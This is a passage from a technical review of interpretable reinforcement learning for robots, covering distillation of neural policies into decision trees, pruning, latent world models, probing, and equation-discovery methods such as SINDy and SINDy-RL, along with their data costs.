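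V(s) is the teacher's estimate of the return from state s, and the minimum is its estimate for the worst action available there. Suppose that 10 cm from the socket, the estimated return is 0.50, and the worst move lowers it to 0.48. The weight is then 0.02. At the rim of the socket, the estimate is 0.90, but the worst move jams the plug and lowers it to 0.10, so the weight is 0.80. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the state at the rim appears 40 times as often as the one 10 cm away. A small tree has only a few splits, and the weighting makes CART use them where a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

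Bastani and colleagues also construct an environment in which the policy that disagrees with the teacher least often is the wrong one to choose. It matches the teacher at almost every step but makes a fatal mistake and earns nothing, while another policy disagrees at most steps but earns nearly the full reward. With DAgger, the worst-case loss of reward can grow with the square of the episode's length. They guarantee that with Q-DAgger it grows in proportion to the length, provided that the student is accurate in the critical states.

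In the original VIPER experiments, its trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's and played perfectly on a version of Pong with named positions instead of pixels. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found that VIPER had no advantage over DAgger on the original Pong game, and Marton's group saw little difference for small trees. The theoretical argument for VIPER's weighting is sound, but it relies on accurate Q-values, which many teachers don't supply. VIPER's trees also fall short of the best available balance of size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*.

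The 2024 paper by Kohler's group introduces INTERPRETER, a method for building decision trees whose questions can compare two readings. In Pong, for example, a sensible rule is to move up when the ball is above the paddle. A tree that tests one reading at a time can only approximate this rule through a series of questions, such as whether the ball is above 10, whether the paddle is below 10, and whether the ball is above 20. A tree that can compare the two positions needs only one question. On the Atari games, no tree of single-reading questions came near its teacher's performance, while INTERPRETER's 64-node trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games. INTERPRETER's trees failed to control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The method turns each tree into a short Python program that people can edit by hand.

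### What the copy costs in data

The number of environment steps varies widely between methods:

| Method | Steps to train the network | Further steps to obtain the tree |
|---|---|---|
| DTPO | none | 15 million |
| SYMPOL | none | 1 million |
| VIPER, as run by Vos and Verwer | 10 million | about 4.7 million |
| INTERPRETER | teacher already trained | 100,000 |

These results come from different tasks and tree sizes, so they don't rank the methods, except for DTPO and VIPER, which Vos and Verwer ran on the same 17 tasks with a limit of 16 leaves. The two methods used nearly the same number of steps in total, 15 million and 14.7 million, and neither was consistently better. VIPER's trees tended to do well when the teacher did. On a three-dimensional navigation task, the teacher and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49. On a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice, VIPER reached 0.62 and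 DTPO only 0.15. Vos and Verwer focused mainly on the quality of the final policies and gave each method a fixed budget, so their results don't show which would have reached a given score first.

The smaller figure for INTERPRETER, 100,000 steps, adds only 1% to the 10 million steps of training, which suggests that copying a teacher takes little extra practice in simulated tasks, where training is long. A real arm taking 10 actions a second would need 2.8 hours to complete 100,000 steps. The plug-insertion system that learned from one demonstration practiced for eight minutes, so copying its policy with that many steps would take about 20 times as long as the original training. An insertion policy might well need fewer steps to copy, and engineers could reuse the teacher's recorded attempts without moving the arm. In most of the simulated tests, though, copying from recorded attempts produced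 worse policies than DAgger.

That insertion policy also relied on two wrist cameras, and a tree that tested individual pixels would make no sense to a reader. Every tree in these experiments received named quantities such as positions, angles and speeds. On a robot that works from images, someone would first have to build and test a system that extracts these quantities, which would require its own data.

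### Comparing 40,000 distilled policies

In the largest study of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues (2025) copied trained networks with behaviour cloning, DAgger or Q-DAgger, using 50,000 or 100,000 steps each time. The copies came from 15 classes: a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of oblique tree (whose tests can combine several readings) and four small networks, the largest with two layers of 16 units. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari games.

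Their two proxies for readability are the time a computer takes to calculate one action and the size of the whole policy in bytes. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as plain Python with no loops or matrix operations. A network normally runs as a few fast matrix multiplications, so its run time doesn't reflect the hundreds of sums a person would have to do one by one. Before this step, policies of the same class got almost the same score whatever their size, which contradicts studies in which people found larger trees harder to follow.

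After the rewriting, trees scored better than networks on calculation time, in line with user studies. On size, a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a tree's size includes many branches that any one decision skips. Both proxies seem reasonable, but neither accounts for what the inputs mean. A question about "distance to the socket" takes as long to compute as one about "reading 14", although the first is easier for a person to understand.

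No class of policy was best on every task. On the lunar lander, a small network gave the best balance of reward and readability, whichever proxy for readability the team used, while on Pong a tree did. This fits SYMPOL's results, in which trees struggled with the lander but did well in grid worlds. Across the simulated robots and Atari games, the average copy performed worse than its teacher. The number of readings in the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, and accounted for 81% of the predictive importance when calculation time was the proxy for readability.

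Every small policy failed on Seaquest, a submarine game, although INTERPRETER's programs had roughly matched their teachers on it a year earlier. The two results are compatible because INTERPRETER's programs only had to match their own teachers, while the later study set a fixed target score of 2,000. INTERPRETER also began by removing every reading that never changed, which cut Seaquest's state from 172 numbers to 54. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from how engineers describe the game to the policy rather than from the size of the tree.

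### When the copy differs from the original

The main objection to distillation is that a tree can agree with the network in almost all situations but differ in the ones that matter. An inspector who read the tree would then approve behaviour that the robot doesn't have.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied a lunar-lander network into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, which chooses among actions using weighted sums of the readings. The tree chose the network's action in 78% of states and the regression in 73%, but the tree earned only 46% of the network's reward, while the regression earned 198%. The network was a weak teacher, which made it easier to outperform, but agreement was still a poor guide to performance. ReShap's examples come only from states that the teacher visits, so it lacks DAgger's protection against compounding errors.

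Larger trees don't always solve the problem. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed copies with up to 1,024 leaves, but on Walker2d the tree scored 1,815 and the teacher 3,917. The tree's scores also varied more than twice as much between episodes as the teacher's, which is consistent with a robot that sometimes walks well and sometimes falls.

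The usual reply is that running the tree on the robot instead of the network removes the mismatch. Engineers can then measure any difference from the network as a change in reward.

A copied policy sometimes scores higher than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic's tree for one version of the lunar lander scored 233, while its teacher scored 149.

This reply is convincing about the explanation, but it doesn't address the loss of performance. A deeper version of the objection, which motivated *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, is that the best small tree may follow a different strategy from the network's. A network might insert a plug with a fluid motion that no small tree can reproduce, while a small tree could succeed by pressing lightly and sliding the plug sideways until it drops in. A tree trained to copy the network may imitate the fluid motion badly and never learn to press and slide. SYMPOL's scores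 on the lunar-lander and pendulum tasks, which beat those of the copied trees, support this argument, but VIPER's results against DTPO show that it doesn't always hold.

Deploying the tree also makes it possible to prove facts about how the policy behaves. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree to play a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom. To prove that the paddle never misses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps. Both the tree and the ball's motion are piecewise linear, so a solver can check every possible start at once. The tree had a perfect score in ordinary play, but the solver found a starting position from which it lost. With a slightly longer paddle, the proof succeeded.

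Testing had missed the fault, which is a strong argument for small policies in safety-critical work. However, the proof requires exact equations for how the environment behaves. Bastani's group could not produce one for the real Atari game because they didn't have its equations. For a pole on a cart, they simplified the equations and proved safety only for the first ten steps. A proof about plug insertion would be only as reliable as its model of friction at the rim.

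It is also unclear how much easier trees are to verify than networks of similar size. Bastani and colleagues report that their proofs scale far better than methods for networks, but Kohler's group object that trees and networks need different solvers, so the times are hard to compare. Kohler's group found that proof times for networks grew exponentially in their own tests, which used 500 random queries per task. This supports keeping networks small, but it doesn't show how they compare with trees.

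### Pruning trees and putting rules above networks

A copied tree is often much larger than necessary, because CART keeps adding questions as long as they improve the fit. Ringer and Tokic prune trees after distillation. Their algorithm runs the policy, counts how often it reaches each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree. If the reward has fallen too far, the algorithm restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately, repeating this until it has isolated the nodes the policy needs.

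On pole balancing, this reduced a tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. On the lunar lander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves averaged 237 and one with 32 leaves averaged 206, still above the score of 200 that counts as solved. Scores did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, and the tree with 121 leaves scored only 137. Individual episode scores varied by around 100 points or more, so choosing the 32-leaf tree for its high score partly selects for luck.

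Removing rarely used branches can also remove important ones. A branch that pulls the arm back when the force spikes might run once in a thousand insertions and still be the most important one in the tree. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after every cut. But this check protects such a branch only if a force spike occurs during the test episodes. Making that likely would take many more trials, so safe pruning could take a long time on a real arm. The study also measures readability by counting leaves, without asking anyone to read the trees.

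*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, a system for tasks that are too hard for small trees. NEXUS uses readable rules only for the high-level choices and leaves the detailed control to neural networks. In Seaquest, it has separate networks for fighting enemies, rescuing divers and returning to the surface, and a short program chooses among them at every step. The program selects the surfacing network if oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers. Otherwise, it selects fighting if an enemy is close, and rescuing if a diver is within reach.

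That program has four rules and needs about three checks per decision. An earlier system that used logical rules to choose joystick movements directly needed 16 rules and about 24 checks. NEXUS also scored higher than purely neural agents on Seaquest. It rescued more divers, which is the game's stated aim, even though rescues earn little reward on their own. After all the enemies were removed, the neural agents did worse, even though the game was easier. The versions of NEXUS with written rules did better, because the rules stopped selecting a skill that was no longer useful.

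Readers can check why the submarine heads for the surface, but not whether it will get there without hitting anything. An equivalent robot arm would have a readable rule for when to retreat from the socket and an opaque network that performs the retreat. Emunds and colleagues say that their rule counts exclude the networks, and they haven't yet tested whether people understand the agents better.

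A language model drafted the rules and a separate reward for each skill from the game's manual, and people then checked and corrected them. The rules therefore don't come from the agent's own experience either, and the human design work isn't included in any of the four data budgets. The agents still trained for 200 million frames per Atari game, as many as the neural baselines, or about 39 days of continuous play.

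## Learned world models and large value networks, and why they are hard to read

Training SYMPOL's trees took a million steps, or about 28 hours of continuous movement for a robot arm that takes 10 actions a second. Engineers working with real robots usually try to learn more from each recorded step. They can train a simulator on the recordings and then train the policy in it, or update large value networks many times on every stored step. Both approaches can greatly reduce the number of robot trials, but they store what is learned in networks that people can't read.

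### Practising inside a latent world model

A latent world model compresses each observation into a latent state, a vector of numbers with no meaning assigned by people. It then predicts how this vector changes when the agent acts. In the Dreamer family of algorithms, the model has four parts:

- The encoder turns the current images and sensor readings, together with the previous latent state and action, into the current latent state z.
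- The dynamics network predicts the next z from the current one and an action, without seeing the next image.
- The reward network predicts the reward from z.
- The decoder tries to rebuild the original images and readings from z.

All four learn together from stored attempts. To train the policy, the program takes a latent state from one of these attempts, lets the policy choose an action, gets the next latent state from the dynamics network and repeats this for up to 16 steps. It scores the imagined sequence as

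G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁵r₁₆ + γ¹⁶v(z₁₆)

where the reward network supplies each r, and v is a value network's estimate of the return after the last imagined step. (Dreamer averages this over several sequence lengths.) If a plug is 40 steps from its socket, no imagined sequence reaches the reward, but the value term can still favour moves that bring the plug closer. A single graphics card can process about 16,000 latent states at once. A robot controlled 20 times a second would need 13 minutes to visit that many.

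Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, ran this method on four robots without simulators or demonstrations. A four-legged robot that started on its back rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. In the same time SAC, a standard algorithm without a world model, learned only to roll over. Two robot arms learned from camera images to move objects between bins, one in 8 hours and the other in 10, and both ended up close to a human operator's speed. A small wheeled robot learned to navigate in 2 hours, but an algorithm without a world model did equally well. The walking result comes from a single training run, so another run might have taken noticeably more or less time.

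More recent systems start from pretrained models or demonstrations. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a pretrained video model to the same kind of training as HIL-SERL, with 20 demonstrations and a human on hand to intervene. It slightly alters the recorded actions from a real attempt and generates video of what would have happened. A separate network judges whether the altered attempt succeeded. Across five tasks on a real arm, average success rose from 56% with HIL-SERL to 82%, and training time fell from 83 minutes to 64. On insertion, success rose from 63% to 95% in half the time.

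Imagined data can also mislead the policy. If every imagined step overstates the value by 0.01 and γ is 0.97, the errors can add up to 0.33, a third of the reward for success. Xue and colleagues therefore use little imagined data while the policy is still uncertain, and more later. WMPO, a method that relies more on imagined attempts, reached only 69% success in their tests and took 547 minutes on average.

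Some systems can learn without robot trials. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trained a world model on six hours of recordings of people steering an arm around a tabletop. Practice inside that model raised success on three real tasks by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, from starting rates of 50 to 55%. The original policy had used 100 demonstrations for each of seven tasks, so the saving in trials depended on considerable human effort.

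The same trade-off appears on a larger scale in the video game Minecraft. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds by playing for 100 million steps. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned to get them from recorded play alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as an earlier agent that learned from recordings.

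*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that a latent model can guide planning only when the target lies near the end of the imagined trajectory, so the successes above don't show that latent models can plan whole tasks.

### Learning more from each stored step

Replaying stored steps is a simpler way to save trials. In the earlier Q-learning example, replaying one stored success 54 times would carry some value back to the first move without moving the arm again.

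Heavy replay makes Q-learning unstable because each update copies the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is 0.1 too high or too low at random. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.55, which is 0.05 too high. Each update passes this excess back to earlier states, and repeated updates on the same few samples add no new evidence to correct it.

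Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, introduced REDQ, which makes 20 updates for every step the agent takes, while SAC normally makes one. To avoid overestimating values, REDQ trains ten value networks and bases each update on the lower of the estimates from two networks chosen at random. On simulated walking tasks, it matched or beat a leading method that used a world model. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, achieved similar sample efficiency with far less computation. Their method, DroQ, uses a small set of networks and regularises them by switching off random units during training and keeping the units' outputs on a steady scale.

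In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) applied this kind of training to the same model of four-legged robot that Wu's group used. The robot learned to walk in 20 minutes, but it didn't have to learn to get up from its back, so its time isn't directly comparable with that of Wu's group. Still, SAC's poor result in the DayDreamer test was probably due more to how little that version learned from each step than to the lack of a world model.

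Larger value networks help too, provided that engineers regularise them. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduces BRO, which uses a value network with about 5 million weights. BRO outperformed leading methods, both those with world models and those without, across 40 simulated tasks. It was also the first method without a world model to come close to the best possible scores on the hardest dog and humanoid tasks. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that favours simple functions even when it has many weights. Substituting it for the usual network was enough to make SAC competitive with the best methods. "Simple" here means that the output varies smoothly, not that a reader can interpret the weights.

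A large value network estimates how good an action is but doesn't explain the estimate. This is less of a problem because engineers can discard the network after training, as they do with DTPO, so a large value network could in principle be used to train a small, readable policy. A world model's encoder is harder to discard because the policy takes the latent state as its input. If engineers put a decision tree on top of Dreamer, the tree would contain tests such as "is unit 14 above 0.3?", which are hard to interpret.

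### How two doors become one state

The game-playing system MuZero has no image decoder. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), its model predicts only the quantities relevant to planning, mainly rewards, values and promising moves. TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, also relies on predictions of reward and value, and it predicts its own next latent state as well.

The principle behind such models is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalised in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is good enough for planning if it gives the same update as the real environment:

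r̂(s, a) + γv(ŝ′) = r(s, a) + γv(s′)

Here r̂ and ŝ′ are the model's predictions, and the equation must hold on average for every action and every value function v that the agent will use. The predicted next state need not resemble the real one as long as its value is right.

Suppose a robot faces a door that is red in half of its attempts and blue in the others. Opening either door earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Waiting earns 0 and changes nothing. For both colours, opening at once is worth 1, and waiting one step before opening is worth 0.97. An encoder can therefore map both images to the same latent state without any error in predicted reward or value. TD-MPC2's extra objective doesn't separate the doors either, because the model can still predict the next latent state from the merged one.

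Merging saves data. If the robot needs 30 attempts to learn to open a door, a model that treats the colours as unrelated could need 30 for each, while a merged model needs 30 in total. But a person might know that the red door leads to an occupied room. If the latent state has no trace of colour, an inspector can't tell from it which door the robot is facing, and engineers can't teach the policy to avoid red doors without retraining the encoder.

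A network need not merge the doors, and one with spare capacity may keep the colour. Whether merging is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful only if different states of the environment always have different latent states and predicting in latent space gives the same result as encoding what really happens. By their definition, the merged model is unfaithful even though it is ideal for the original task.

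### What the image decoder costs

With a decoder, merging the doors into one state increases the reconstruction error. Suppose the door fills 100 pixels, with red stored as (1, 0, 0) and blue as (0, 0, 1). Given the merged state, the decoder's best prediction is the average, a purple door, which has a squared error of 0.5 per pixel, or 50 per image. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record the colour.

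The same calculation gives small objects little weight. A target of 4 pixels with the same colour contrast adds an error of only 2, even if the whole reward depends on it. The irrelevant door colour adds 25 times as much image error. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note in *From World Models to World Action Models* that backgrounds, lighting and textures all use up capacity in this way.

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing the decoder from DreamerV3. Its replacement for the decoder compares an embedding of each image with a vector computed from the latent state. Training makes matching entries of the two vectors correlated, so that the latent state keeps information about the image. It also makes all other pairs of entries uncorrelated, so that the entries don't all carry the same information.

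On 20 standard control tasks and 50 arm-manipulation tasks, the versions with and without a decoder performed about equally well for the same number of steps. Removing the decoder cut computing time from 7.0 to 4.4 hours per million steps but did not reduce the amount of robot data needed. The team then shrank the important objects, for example by making a ball a twelfth of its usual size. On these tasks, the version without a decoder scored much higher after the same amount of practice, so here the agent needed more data with the decoder than without it.

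The team also hid parts of the image to map which ones changed the policy's output. On a task with a shrunken target, their policy's output depended mostly on the area around the target, while the maps for other methods were diffuse. The agent that couldn't produce pictures was therefore easier to explain in this one respect, though the published maps cover only a couple of examples.

Removing the decoder without a good replacement can be very damaging. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, tested this on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with a million steps for each agent they trained. The score gives extra weight to rare achievements:

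| World model | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with decoder | 14.5% |
| Decoder removed, nothing in its place | 3.2% |
| DreamerPro, an earlier method without a decoder | 4.7% |
| MuDreamer, an earlier method without a decoder | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP, which predicts the next image's embedding | 16.2% |

The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 could be due to chance. DreamerV3 also collected more total reward (11.7, against 9.8 for Dreamer-CDP), so the decoder may still have helped on this task. A related method in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) did better than the methods it was compared with on navigation tasks that require long memory, and about as well on standard control tasks.

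The original DreamerV3 paper tested what happens when either the image errors or the reward and value errors are stopped from shaping the latent state, and found that Dreamer depended mostly on the images. This is compatible with the newer results, despite seeming at first to contradict them. A robot that rarely receives a reward needs something else to predict at every step, and an image embedding can serve that purpose as well as the image itself.

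Several of the strongest recent systems still generate pictures. Dreamer 4 compresses video with a network trained to reconstruct each frame, so people can watch its imagined games. *DreamFAR* (2026) presents a robot world model that people can steer live, 10 times a second for minutes at a time, across more than 1,000 tasks. Other developers have given up readable steps for efficiency. The robotics company Astribot replaced written reasoning with latent states in its Lumo-2 model because, according to its paper *Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026), written reasoning is inflexible, scales poorly and adds delay.

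### What a decoded picture leaves open

Hauri and Zenke also trained a decoder to produce pictures for people, without letting its errors affect the world model. This does not fully remove the trade-off, because the decoder can only recover what the latent state keeps. With the merged doors, it would produce a purple door or, if it were a more powerful image generator, a convincing door of either colour.

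Even an accurate picture of an imagined future doesn't explain the agent's decision. Wu and colleagues decoded one imagined future in which an orange ball turned into a green one. The decoded images show that the model didn't preserve the ball's colour, but not whether the policy used the colour. If every ball earns the same reward, the mistake may be harmless.

The policy's input is the latent state, not the decoded image. Two latent states could decode to nearly identical images and still lead to different actions, because the decoder may leave out a small difference that the policy depends on. A trained Dreamer policy also computes its action directly from the latent state, without first predicting future states. A video decoded from the model's predictions therefore shows a forecast that the policy didn't use to choose its action.

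Systems such as TD-MPC2 plan at every step, so the imagined sequence does help determine the action, and decoding it would come closer to explaining that action. But the planner ranks sequences by scores computed from latent states, and the decoded picture doesn't show which detail raised the score. To find out whether the door's colour mattered, someone has to change it and check whether the action changes. They can do this with stored images, without further robot trials.

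### Reading latent states with probes

A probe is a small network trained to recover a known quantity, such as the angle of a joint, from the latent state. Engineers train it after the world model, which they leave unchanged. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which trains without rewards, on three simple simulated tasks. They compared the errors with those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of that baseline, and velocity errors between 3 and 22%. Velocity is harder to recover because a single image of a swinging pole doesn't show which way it is moving.

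Successful probing doesn't mean the model predicts well. In one test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state and added noise only to its predictions. The reward fell, but probes still recovered the state perfectly. A probe may also find information that the policy never uses.

They therefore also measured how accurate the predictions were. Given the starting observations and a list of actions, the model predicts its latent state some steps ahead. They compare this with the latent state the encoder produces from the actual later observations. A score of 100% means a perfect match, and 0% means the prediction is no better than guessing the average.

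DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite poor predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for errors in the dynamics network. When they supplied TD-MPC2 with the true velocities on a pole-balancing task, its 10-step prediction score rose from 30% to 81%, but the reward hardly changed. An engineer who studied TD-MPC2's predictions to learn why it balances the pole so well could easily be studying the wrong part of the system.

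### Building structure into the latent state

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, tried to make the dynamics themselves accurate. Most latent models predict the next latent state outright. World2vec predicts its rate of change, f, and adds this to the current state:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δt · f(zₜ, aₜ)

Training uses no rewards. It compares the model's predictions with the encoder's output over 10 to 40 consecutive steps, which penalizes small errors that build up over time. To act, a planner encodes images of the goal, tries many action sequences in latent space and chooses the one that stays closest to the goal state.

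The table gives results from camera images, with a maximum reward of 1,000 per task. The agreement column measures how closely the latent states from separate training runs match, ignoring differences such as rotation and scaling.

| Model | Weights | Prediction score at 1 second | Agreement between runs | Pendulum | Two-joint arm | Pole on cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52% | 43% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
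| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 16% | 88% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 0% | 99.5% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| World2vec | 0.3 million | 98% | 96% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

World2vec predicted far better with a fraction of the weights, and controlled two of the three systems well. It failed to balance the pole on the cart, but DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 both succeeded. World2vec learned from 200,000 images of random movement in each environment and needed an example of the goal, whereas the other two learned from rewards as they practised. The results therefore don't establish which method needs the least data.

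Because world2vec's latent states agree closely between training runs, much of an inspector's map of what they encode should carry over to the next run, whereas a map of DreamerV3's latent state may be of little use after retraining. Plots of world2vec's latent states for the two-joint arm also reflected how each joint moves. The joint that can turn all the way round traced a closed loop, and the one with a limited range traced an open line.

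However, the version that controlled these systems used an ordinary network for f, with about 42,000 weights. Schmidt and colleagues separately tested a readable version, in which f is a short sum of terms such as products of latent variables. On 71 chaotic systems that involve no actions, it predicted about as well as the network. For one well-behaved system, they recovered equations close to the true ones, but only after using the true state values to translate the latent variables into physical ones. To do the same on a robot arm, engineers would need separate measurements of the physical variables.

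## Models built from equations and symbols

If a robot's sensors measure physical variables such as angles and speeds, engineers can fit equations to the readings without using a latent state. The resulting world model may be only one line long, and on suitable tasks it needs far less data than a neural network. This is the strongest case that a model can be both readable and sample-efficient.

### Finding a pendulum's equation

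The best-known method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assumes that only a few terms govern how a system moves, and it picks them from a list of candidates an engineer writes in advance. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

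Suppose a motor swings a pendulum, and sensors record the angle θ (zero when it hangs straight down), the angular velocity ω and the motor's torque u. In this invented example, the true angular acceleration is

ω̇ = −9.8 sin θ − 0.1ω + u

The three terms stand for gravity, friction and the motor. The engineer doesn't know this equation and offers a library of eight candidate terms: 1, θ, ω, u, sin θ, cos θ, ω² and θω. For each recorded moment, the program calculates all eight values and writes them in one row of a table, Θ(X). It puts the measured accelerations in a column, Y, and looks for the coefficients Ξ that come closest to satisfying

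Y = Θ(X)Ξ

Twenty recorded moments give 20 equations for 8 unknown coefficients. Ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients almost instantly because the equations are linear in them, even though sin θ is not linear in θ.

Noise in the measurements gives nearly every term some weight, so the first fit might be

ω̇ = 0.02 + 0.6θ − 0.11ω + 0.99u − 10.4 sin θ − 0.01 cos θ + 0.003ω² − 0.004θω

SINDy now sets every coefficient below a chosen threshold, say 0.05, to zero and fits the remaining terms again. The θ term remains after this round because θ and sin θ rise together at moderate angles, so a larger coefficient on one can offset a smaller coefficient on the other. With four terms removed, the new fit might give θ a coefficient of only 0.03, and the next round removes it. The last fit contains only the terms for gravity, friction and the motor.

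A threshold of 0.2 would also remove the friction term, so the model's pendulum would never stop swinging. If the threshold is too low, the equation keeps terms that only fit the noise. The recordings must also cover enough of the motion. If the pendulum never swings more than 6 degrees, θ and sin θ differ by less than 0.2%, so the recordings give SINDy almost no basis for choosing between them.

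To estimate uncertainty, engineers fit an ensemble by repeating the procedure on random resamples of the data, often leaving out a few candidate terms each time. They then take the median of each coefficient. If the gravity coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the ensemble, the predicted acceleration is uncertain by 0.3 when the pendulum is horizontal but by 0.03 when it is 6 degrees from vertical. Engineers can then collect more data where the fits' predictions differ most.

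In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, Arora, Castro da Silva and Moss (2022) recovered the equations of a simulated pendulum to four decimal places from a single attempt of 20 steps. Of the 99 available coefficients, 10 were non-zero. A policy trained using these equations learned to swing the pendulum up with about 60 times less data than SAC and about 40 times less than MBPO, whose neural world model had 613,036 parameters.

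Real sensors make the task harder because the program usually has to calculate accelerations from successive readings. At 100 readings a second, errors of 0.001 radians in the angle can produce an error of 40 in the acceleration, about four times the largest value of the gravity term. Li and colleagues recommend smoothing the data or using versions of SINDy that avoid calculating derivatives point by point.

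### Training a policy inside the equations

Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, built a full training loop around this method:

1. Take random or preset actions in the original environment and record what happens.
2. Fit an ensemble of equations that predict the next state.
3. Train a neural-network policy inside the equations with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Restart the attempt whenever a predicted state leaves set bounds, because errors in such equations can grow without limit.
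4. Run the policy in the original environment, add the new recordings to the data and return to step 2.

In the main test, a simulated cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The library contained only constants, single readings and products of two readings, while the true equations divide by an expression that depends on the pole's angle. The approximation error was therefore above zero whatever the coefficients. The equations were still good enough to train a policy in, as long as the loop kept refitting them. The first fit had too little data from near the upright position, so it put the balance point slightly to one side, and a policy trained only on that fit would have steered the pole to the wrong place. By the 25th fit, the policy could balance the pole.

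Across 20 training runs, SINDy-RL typically needed about 100 times fewer interactions than PPO alone. When Zolman's group replaced the equations with neural networks, the same loop failed to learn the task, as did an established method that uses neural dynamics models. The group suspects that the networks would have succeeded with much more data.

A library of purely linear terms failed too. Gravity pulls the pole back when it is near the hanging position and pushes it away when it is near upright, and one linear equation can't describe both. Linear equations are the easiest to read, so this suggests that the saving in samples came from choosing a form that suited the task rather than from readability.

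PPO is also a weak baseline because it uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it, whereas methods such as REDQ and DroQ replay old steps many times. The hundredfold saving would probably shrink against those methods. Arora's group compared against SAC, which also replays old steps, so their comparison is more convincing in this respect, but their tasks were easier.

The journal version of the method, *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues, 2025), adds further tasks. The table combines results from both versions.

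| Simulated task | Reduction in interactions compared with PPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | about 100-fold | Matched PPO |
| Three-segment swimmer | 50-fold | Best policy scored nearly 30% higher |
| Reducing drag on a cylinder | about 20-fold | 8.7% less drag, against 8.9% for PPO's best policy |
| Protecting a wing from a gust | about 14-fold | Matched PPO's final median score |

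The savings matter most for the wing, where each step of the fluid simulation took about 45 seconds. Training time fell from 185 hours to 14. But to keep the library small, the team first compressed 318 sensor readings into a few combined quantities. The resulting equations are short, but a term such as "the square of quantity 3" is much less informative than sin θ.

The cylinder results varied widely between runs. After 13,000 interactions, half of the 20 policies had outperformed PPO's best, but the bottom quarter performed poorly. Equations fitted early in training can give misleading predictions, and some policies never recovered from them.

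SINDy-RL can also fit an equation for the reward. The swimmer earned reward for the speed of its whole body, which its sensors did not measure. The fitted reward used only the forward speed of the front segment. An engineer can quickly see how that differs from the real goal.

The equations reduce practice in the original environment, but not necessarily total practice. In *Learning from Less*, Dixit (2025) used 75 interactions to fit equations for a car that has to climb a hill. The policy then practised for about 65,000 steps in a simulation based on those equations, compared with 100,000 steps for a policy trained in the original environment. Replacing 100,000 steps of movement with 75 would be a very large saving on a real robot, though training would still take a lot of computation.

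### From a neural policy to a short formula

SINDy-RL trains a neural network as its policy, so a reader can inspect the equations that model the cart but not the policy that controls it. Zolman's group therefore copied each policy into a polynomial. They generated examples by running the network inside the fitted equations, so copying required no further steps in the original environment.

On the cart-pole task, a polynomial with at most 55 coefficients behaved much like the 4,674-parameter network it was copied from. In a test with three cylinders in a flow, a 66-term polynomial outperformed the original network at flow speeds that neither was trained on. The polynomial for the single cylinder did much worse than its network, reducing drag by 3.7% compared with 8.7%. That network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in opposite directions, which a smooth polynomial can't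 reproduce.

Even a successful copy of this size is only partly readable. A person could calculate one action from its 55 coefficients, but would struggle to tell from them how the cart behaves once the pole passes the horizontal.

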